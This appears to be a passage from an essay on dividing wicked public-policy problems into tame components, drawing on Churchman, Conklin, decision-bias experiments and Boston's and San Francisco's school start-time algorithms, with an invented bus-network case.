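Some of the obvious remedies have already failed in experiments. Chang and colleagues gave people a key that translated every verbal rating into a number, but the number shown in the choice itself still had extra influence. The same happened when they gave a price as a range, such as $25 to $45. In another experiment, adding tick marks to the bars and making people wait ten seconds while they considered the options didn't remove the effect either. A range is still worth giving because it shows the council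 how uncertain a forecast is.

There is better evidence for putting every quality in the same form. In the promotion experiment, people made similar choices whether both qualities were in numbers or both were in words. The bus report could therefore rate every aspect of each plan in words and put the exact boardings in an appendix. Or it could find a number for the dark stops, such as the share of evening passengers who would wait at an unlit one, though that would measure lighting rather than fear. If no decent number exists, the researchers advise stressing the size of whatever the presenter can't quantify, according to Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*. For a patient with terminal cancer, that might be a treatment's effect on her quality of life, which is harder to quantify than the months the treatment might add. Chang and colleagues left it to future research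 to confirm that making such information easier to compare reduces the bias.

The assistant should also list what it didn't assess, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that it should name each item. The warning that the categories were probably incomplete and the line for other problems both had little effect, but students who saw the missing branches by name attributed 39 or 53 per cent of the failures to them. For example, the list should say "waiting after dark", "taxi vouchers" and "people who no longer try to use the bus" rather than "other social factors". It should describe these in about as much detail as the assessed items, since dividing either group into more items may make that group seem more important. The experiments support naming causes of failure, but they didn't test whether naming a neglected value changes a council's decision.

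An assistant can only list the omissions it knows about. Slovic and colleagues collected common oversights in expert assessments of risk, some of which would make useful prompts. One is how people respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss can increase. Another is a single event that disables several supposedly independent systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. In the bus town, somebody could ask whether families will sell a car once the new service starts, and whether closing any one bridge would stop every route.

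Asking the experts whether they have missed anything isn't enough. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

The wording of a question also affects people's answers. Slovic and colleagues report a study that asked four groups about the same death rates in different ways. For heart attacks, one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people affected would die, and its typical answer was 13,011. Another group estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and its answer was equivalent to 131 deaths per 100,000. The actual figure was 16,250. Before relying on an estimate of how many residents would lose their bus, the council could also ask how many would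 keep theirs and check whether the two answers add up to the total. This would expose an inconsistency but wouldn't show which answer was wrong.

Finally, councillors can record a view before they see the scores. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think for themselves. One required people to decide before seeing an AI system's advice. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, though people liked them less. The experiment did not measure whether people kept their priorities.

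A councillor can record her view before reading the report and still follow Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's advice to delay the overall judgment. She writes down what she thinks the network should achieve, whom it must keep serving and what she would give up for that, but doesn't name a plan. If she wrote down "plan B" on the first day, she might spend the next month defending it. After reading the report, she marks every point on which she has changed her mind and gives the reason. The council can check a reason such as "The forecast shows that hardly anyone would use the late bus". If she has dropped the late bus and can't say why, she should check whether the report mentioned it at all.

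## Testing whether the split has left out the original problem

A councillor who wrote down her priorities before reading the assistant's report can notice that the late bus has dropped out of the discussion. But her notes won't help if the whole town misunderstood the problem when she wrote them. Critics of splitting expect this to happen often, because they think people come to understand a wicked problem while trying to solve it.

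### The objection as an argument

The objection runs as follows:

1. People come to understand a wicked problem only by working on solutions to it.
2. Nobody can check a component until somebody has fixed its question and its specification.
3. So whoever divides the task fixes part of the definition of the problem before people understand it, and without their agreement.
4. Once the components have passed their checks, people treat that definition as settled.

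If all of this is true, a town can get correct answers to a different problem from the one it has and believe that it has made progress.

Rittel and Webber argued from examples such as poverty that understanding and solving go together. Conklin (2001), in *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity*, adds an experiment. In the 1980s, researchers at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation asked experienced chip designers who had never worked on elevators to design the elevator controls for an office building while thinking aloud. The designers began choosing processors almost at once, went back to the requirements, and then returned to the design, although the textbook method was to analyse the requirements before designing a solution.

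Conklin gives an example of the designers' reasoning. They first thought that idle elevators should return to the first floor, then that only one needed to wait there and the others could spread out. But a cleaner has to vacuum the elevators, so they considered a switch to bring them all down, which raised the question of what would happen in an emergency. Their understanding of the problem was still changing at the end of the session.

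The experiment doesn't quite establish Conklin's conclusion that people can understand such a problem only by creating possible solutions. Someone who had already built twenty elevator systems might have started with a better list of requirements. Nobody disputed what the elevators were for, so the task was also closer to designing a house for one client than to the town's argument about buses. But if a single expert keeps learning about the problem until the end, a town with several camps probably still has more to learn when somebody writes the specification.

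### Churchman's warning

C. West Churchman, another critic, thought that splitting could also deceive people. He heard Rittel talk about wicked problems at a seminar and described the idea in an editorial, *Wicked Problems* (1967), six years before Rittel and Webber's paper. Churchman wrote that practitioners of operations research, which uses mathematical models to improve decisions, would carve off a piece of a wicked problem, find a feasible solution to it, and leave the rest to a manager. This is almost exactly the split between tame components and residual judgment. Churchman thought it only hid the danger, so that the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites".

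Churchman proposed that it is morally wrong to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole. He knew this would sound ridiculous to colleagues who had been taught to take on only feasible problems. They could answer that an honest analyst tells the manager which parts remain unsolved. Churchman found this answer weak, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection will give the manager the impression that most of the work is done, whatever the analyst says. The fault-tree experiments support his suspicion, since a warning that the tree was incomplete did little to change people's estimates.

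Rittel and Webber objected more narrowly to planners who treat a wicked problem as tame or tame it too early, and a planner could meet that objection by waiting. Nobody could follow Churchman's principle literally, since it would condemn a mechanic for repairing a bus's brakes before the town had settled its transport policy. But Churchman didn't ban such work. He ended by asking whether, in his profession, informing the manager means protecting oneself legally or reaching a deep mutual understanding of what remains unsolved. The second duty is demanding, but people who solve components can try to fulfil it.

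Conklin describes how people falsely tame a problem, with violence in schools as his main example. They can define the problem more narrowly, for example as how to install metal detectors at every entrance. They can choose a measure of success, such as injuries on school property, which may fall to zero while fights increase just outside the gates. They can announce that they have solved the problem, or insist that it is just like an earlier one. They can also give up on finding a good solution and follow orders, or declare that only a few solutions exist and ask people to pick one.

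Conklin regards these as mistakes, though several overlap with the ways of taming that Roberts presents as options for managers. He claims that taming a wicked problem always fails in the long run, but he supports this with examples rather than a count of successes and failures. His list is more useful as a set of warning signs. The bus assistant showed at least two of them when it measured success by boardings and residents near a stop, and offered the council four plans.

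### Replies to the objection

One reply is that wickedness comes in degrees and kinds, as Conklin concedes. In his example, landing astronauts on the moon involved some wicked subproblems, but the goal never changed and everyone could tell whether the engineers had reached it. Head (2022), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, questions the usual sorting of problems into simple, complex and wicked, and examines what makes some harder to resolve than others. In a 2017 paper, John Alford and Head rated the difficulty of the problem separately from the difficulty of getting the people involved to work together. Guy Peters, also in 2017, argued that writers had stretched the term to cover problems that are merely hard. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe (2019) rejected the division between wicked and tame, and preferred to ask how far apart the participants are politically.

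This reply shows that people can understand at least some parts of some tasks called wicked before working on solutions. Both camps in the bus town understood the budget limit before anyone drew a route. But the reply doesn't help the town work out which other parts it can safely fix in advance, and Conklin warns that a problem can look tame from the outside. He imagines a car company that sets out to build stronger doors. The doors become heavier and twice as expensive, the suspension and brakes need adjusting, and soon the managers are asking whether to build the car at all.

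Falk Daviter's paper *Coping, taming or solving* suggests another reply. If coping, taming and solving are different aims, we shouldn't criticise a town that tames part of its problem for failing to solve the whole. Daviter argues that none of the three is always best, and that each needs its own justification. Head also expects that governments will often settle for coping, limiting and stabilising a problem they can't finally solve.

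People who reply in this way are right that a successful check doesn't have to make anyone think the problem is settled. Whether it does in a particular town depends on what people there believe after the checks, and Churchman doubted that stating modest aims would be enough to prevent that belief. For example, a council that promises "a timetable that fits the budget" may keep its promise and still announce that it has fixed the buses.

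The most promising reply draws on the idea of small wins. Karl Weick argued in 1984 that people who define a social problem on a huge scale become too overwhelmed to act well, and that they should look for small wins, which are concrete, complete results of moderate importance. A small win can attract allies and show people what to try next. Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf (2019) proposed evaluating work on wicked problems by identifying small wins and asking whether they build up into larger changes. They distinguish small wins from easy results that leave everything else as it was.

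Weick's approach is compatible with the idea that people learn by working on solutions. Under his approach, fixing a component need not fix the definition of the whole problem, because people can learn from the component and then revise the definition. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* gives this some indirect support by arguing that Rittel and Webber compared planning with a simplified picture of engineering, and that problems in natural science are more complex than they allowed. A scientist can change her question halfway through a project and still check her results.

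The reply succeeds only if someone goes back to the definition of the problem. In Roberts' example, officials put up notices about polluted fish. That was a concrete, complete result, but it did not help the lake unless the notices led someone to ask where the pollution came from.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston used an algorithm to improve its school bus routes and then tried to use it to change school start times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe their work on both in *From School Buses to Start Times*.

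Routing the buses was close to a tame component. The district had planned the routes by hand and needed 650 buses. The researchers kept the start times the same and found routes that needed only 530. The district took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average pupil's ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Changing the start times could have reduced the number of buses to 450, because one bus can serve several schools if they start at different times. But start times also affect when teenagers sleep and when parents can work. Most of the start times dated from 1990, when the city planned to rotate schools through three start times every five years but never did. About 74 per cent of high school students started before 8.00, although paediatricians recommend 8.30 or later. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in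 poorer ones.

#### What the model optimised

The district began with a survey in autumn 2016, in which parents and staff scored every quarter-hour from 7.00 to 9.30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The district gave parents twice the weight of staff, and the researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0. The rescaling reduced the noise from people who scored every time high or every time low. It also hid how much people cared, since a parent with a mild preference and a parent who might lose her job both ended up with scores from 0 to 1.

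Times between 8.00 and 8.30 were the most popular, but parents disagreed even within a single school. Each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore stopped trying to optimise the survey score and turned to broader goals from its consultations. It wanted high schools to start after 8.00, elementary schools to finish by 4.00, schools with many special-needs pupils to have priority, and savings on buses to go to classrooms. It also wanted to share the benefits fairly.

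The model combined the goals in a weighted sum. For a proposed set of start times, it calculated

η₁C₁ + η₂C₂ + … + ηₖCₖ

where each *C* measures how badly the times do on one objective and each *η* is the weight policymakers give that objective. Some costs depend on one school, such as the cost of starting a high school at 7.30. Others depend on a pair, such as how much time a bus would waste between two schools. The program changed the times of a few schools while holding the rest constant, kept any improvement, and repeated this until it found no more. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district.

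The chosen plan would have reduced the share of high school students starting before 8.00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4.00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would make up to $18 million available for classrooms. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, puts the savings at up to $15 million in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). She also reports that about 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8.00 and 9.00, the most desirable slot. Under the old times, 39 per cent of white students started in that slot, the highest share of any group.

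#### The protest

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the new approach. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, describes this as a vote for the schedule, but Bertsimas and colleagues say the committee approved a policy of optimising the agreed criteria. The difference matters because people can support a list of criteria and then reject the first schedule that meets it.

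Families rejected this plan as soon as they saw it. It would have changed the start times of 84 per cent of schools, moving some elementary schools from 9.30 to 7.15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and five city councillors asked for a delay. Protesters carried signs saying that students were not widgets. According to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*, the superintendent withdrew the plan within two weeks and had left his job six months later. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a delay to adjust the weights and constraints, but Goodman writes that the city abandoned the new start times. The city did keep the new bus routes.

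#### Why families rejected the plan

Some people blamed the process. Roy Lincoln Karp, a parent who supported the protesters' complaint about how the district had acted, made this case in *BPS Parent*.

The district had reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach, but Goodman writes that it hadn't shown families how their own schedules would change or let them try out the model. She quotes Joichi Ito of MIT, who thought people would have judged the plan better on the whole if they had understood its aims, though he doubted that privileged families would give up good start times voluntarily.

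Others blamed the families who stood to lose. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively". The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at one meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan. They argued that poorer households would find the new times harder to manage because they have less flexibility.

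A third explanation is the size of the change. The researchers could add a penalty for moving a school away from its current time, and discussed this with the district, but stability wasn't one of the four main goals. Goodman suggests that a more stable plan might have won more support. It would also have been less equitable, because families who already had the best times would have kept more of them.

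The size of the change and the missing criterion fit the evidence better than simple misunderstanding does. A parent who fully understood the benefits of sleep for teenagers could still have no one to look after a six-year-old in the afternoon. Fewer people responded to the survey in schools with more disadvantaged students, and the researchers couldn't tell whether poorer households wanted different times because of their work. The process was also partly at fault, since better meetings might have revealed the difficulty earlier. Without a second plan to compare, nobody can say how much each cause contributed, or whether families would have accepted any large change.

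The episode also supports the claim that people learn about a problem from proposed solutions. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few parents had thought about school times and teenage sleep before the district commissioned the algorithm. The bus routes were a small win that made the larger change seem possible, and the proposed schedule then showed families what they would lose from that change. In *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, INFORMS, the professional association for operations research, nevertheless called the Boston project a "blueprint" for complex policy problems. The routing results justify some of this praise, but Churchman would have recognised the danger of judging the whole project by them.

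#### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian describes a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in which policymakers know the goals but can't find a schedule that meets them, while researchers have the algorithms but don't know enough about the policy. The team therefore looked for many good-enough schedules instead of a single best one. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see new options. According to UVA Darden, the program produced a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston.

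San Francisco adopted new times in April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. A year later, a survey of elementary school parents and staff suggested that a majority approved. This is encouraging, but the two cities differed in other ways. In San Francisco, a new state law required later start times, and families had fewer routines to lose because pupils were learning at home during the pandemic. Only the officials used the tool, so the project doesn't show what would happen if families could use it. It does show how people can use a fast solver to work out what they want, so the objection's main point can serve as advice about how to split a task.

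### Four tests for a finished split

No author proposes the following tests as a set. They are a synthesis of the warnings from Churchman and Conklin, the replies to the objection, and the experience in Boston:

1. Can the people affected add an option or a criterion after they have seen the results?
2. Does changing one component void another's specification?
3. Can each party find its own problem stated somewhere in the result?
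4. Can people undo the decision?

Nobody has measured whether projects that pass these tests turn out better than those that fail, but the tests can still expose specific omissions before a town acts.

#### Adding an option or a criterion

A town passes this test if a resident can ask for something new and get an answer from a new run, even if the budget won't cover the request. Boston's model could have included a penalty for large changes, but families saw the schedule only after the committee had approved the criteria. By contrast, *Optimization Meets Participation* describes a way of drawing school zones in which the people concerned use interactive tools to choose constraints and, when no map can satisfy all of them, work out which ones to relax.

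With this openness, someone who has seen the results can invent a criterion that suits her own street, and opponents can delay a decision indefinitely by asking for one more criterion. The council can limit both problems by announcing the number of rounds in advance and asking, for each new criterion, for a reason that doesn't mention any particular plan. "People need to get home after an evening shift" would qualify.

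#### Changing one component

Splitting the choice of Boston's school start times into a separate problem for each school would fail. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), each bus serves several schools, so the district warned that changing one school's time would affect other schools' routes or greatly increase costs.

In the routing research, Bertsimas and colleagues also measured how many more buses were needed when such pieces were solved separately. On 20 artificial school districts, they needed an average of 304 buses when they chose the plan with the fewest buses for each school separately. When they kept several good plans for each school and chose among them by considering the whole district, they needed 244, about 20 per cent fewer. Using the fewest buses for each school meant longer routes, which are harder to link together,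 so it was very hard to use the same bus for several schools.

A town can run this test by changing each component a little and repeating the checks on all the others. If a ten-minute change to one route makes three others fail their checks, the town should plan those routes together. A dependency does no harm if somebody has written it down and will repeat the affected checks. Approving the components one at a time is dangerous because each approval makes the next change harder.

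#### Finding each party's problem

Every group should write down its problem in its own words before it sees the result, then look for that problem in the result. It might appear as a criterion, a constraint, or an item in the list of things the assistant didn't assess, and it doesn't have to be solved. If it doesn't appear at all, the split has left it out, and checking the components won't reveal the omission.

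A split can use the same word as the original problem and still leave out the concern behind it. Boston's plan did very well on the district's measure of equity, because students of every race would have had about the same access to good start times. The civil rights groups were worried about how hard it would be for poorer families to adapt. Both concerns are about equity, but the analysis included only the first. The person who raised the problem, not the analyst, should therefore judge whether the result includes it.

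#### Undoing the decision

Boston passed this test unintentionally. The district withdrew the schedule about nine months before it was due to start, so no child had to be in class at 7.15 because of it. After a year on the schedule, parents would have changed jobs and paid for childcare, and a second change would have disrupted their lives again. The test should therefore include an estimate of the expense and disruption a reversal would cause after a week, a month and a year, and who would bear them.

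It should also check whether one household can get relief without overturning the whole plan. Goodman points out that Boston's process gave unhappy families no way to do this, and that nobody had asked the researchers to build a tool for it. She suggests that a model fast enough to find a schedule for the city might also show a family how much its request would burden everyone else. The bus council could similarly answer each appeal with the number of other passengers the change would delay.

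### The hospital that moved

In the invented town, the council had four bus plans, A to D, and has dropped D. Every plan fits into 1,000 service hours. A volunteer has travelled from the largest estate to the hospital on the main road and arrived before nine. Before choosing between A, B and C, the council asks residents to look for their own problems in the assistant's report.

A woman on the estate has written, "I can't get to my appointments." She looks for this in the report and finds only "residents near a stop". She lives 100 metres from one, so she counts as served under every plan that gives her a bus. But the hospital moved its outpatient clinics to a new site outside the town eighteen months ago. The old building kept its name, its sign and a few wards, and everyone still calls it the hospital, so the volunteer had gone to the stop there.

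Suppose the council then goes through its last hundred bus complaints and finds that 70 began after the move. People with cars now drive to the clinics, adding to the traffic on the main road, and people without cars miss appointments or pay for taxis. One camp had noticed the traffic and asked for frequent buses, while the other had noticed the stranded neighbours and asked for more stops. Each had described part of the same problem, and the assistant had turned their descriptions into two criteria. None of the four plans goes to the new site, so no choice of weights could have helped.

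The boarding forecasts had hidden the problem further. The assistant had based them on recent journeys, which didn't include people who had given up on the bus. Fewer people now travelled to the old building, so the assistant predicted little demand from patients.

Since the council allows new options, residents ask for a bus from the station to the clinics. The round trip takes 40 minutes, so one bus can run every hour. If plan B uses 936 service hours, running the bus 13 hours a day, six days a week, adds 78 and brings the total to 1,014, which is too many. But the clinics open only on weekdays, and running the bus 12 hours a day for five days adds 60, for a total of 996.

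The new route fits, but it changes what the other checks assumed. If the town keeps all its trips, plan B's round trips could previously have stretched from 60 minutes to 64 without exceeding the town's limit, but with the clinic bus even 61 minutes is too long. The new bus also needs the station's single bay, and its passengers need a connection from the estates. Somebody has to recheck the budget, the station and the drivers' shifts before calling the revised plan feasible.

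The bus may not be the best answer, either. The hospital could hold some clinics in the old building two days a week, or give people from the estates appointments later in the morning. The council can't order the hospital to do either, and nobody had invited the hospital to the discussions because everyone had agreed that the problem was about buses. The council now has to ask who else has a stake in the problem, which is the question Roberts' decision tree starts with.

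Thirty of the complaints had causes other than the clinics, and some residents still want a stop near every house so that they can get to work or to the shops. It would therefore be a mistake to redefine the town's problem as a hospital problem. The tests could also have missed the hospital problem if the woman had stopped coming to meetings after the clinics moved and no interviewer had visited her. Every party in the room might then still have found its own problem in the report.

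The council decides to run the clinic bus for three months before it signs a contract for any of the networks. It can cancel the trial with a few weeks' notice. It asks the clinics to count appointments missed by patients from the estates before and during the trial. If the number hardly changes, the council will have to ask the patients again what is keeping them away.
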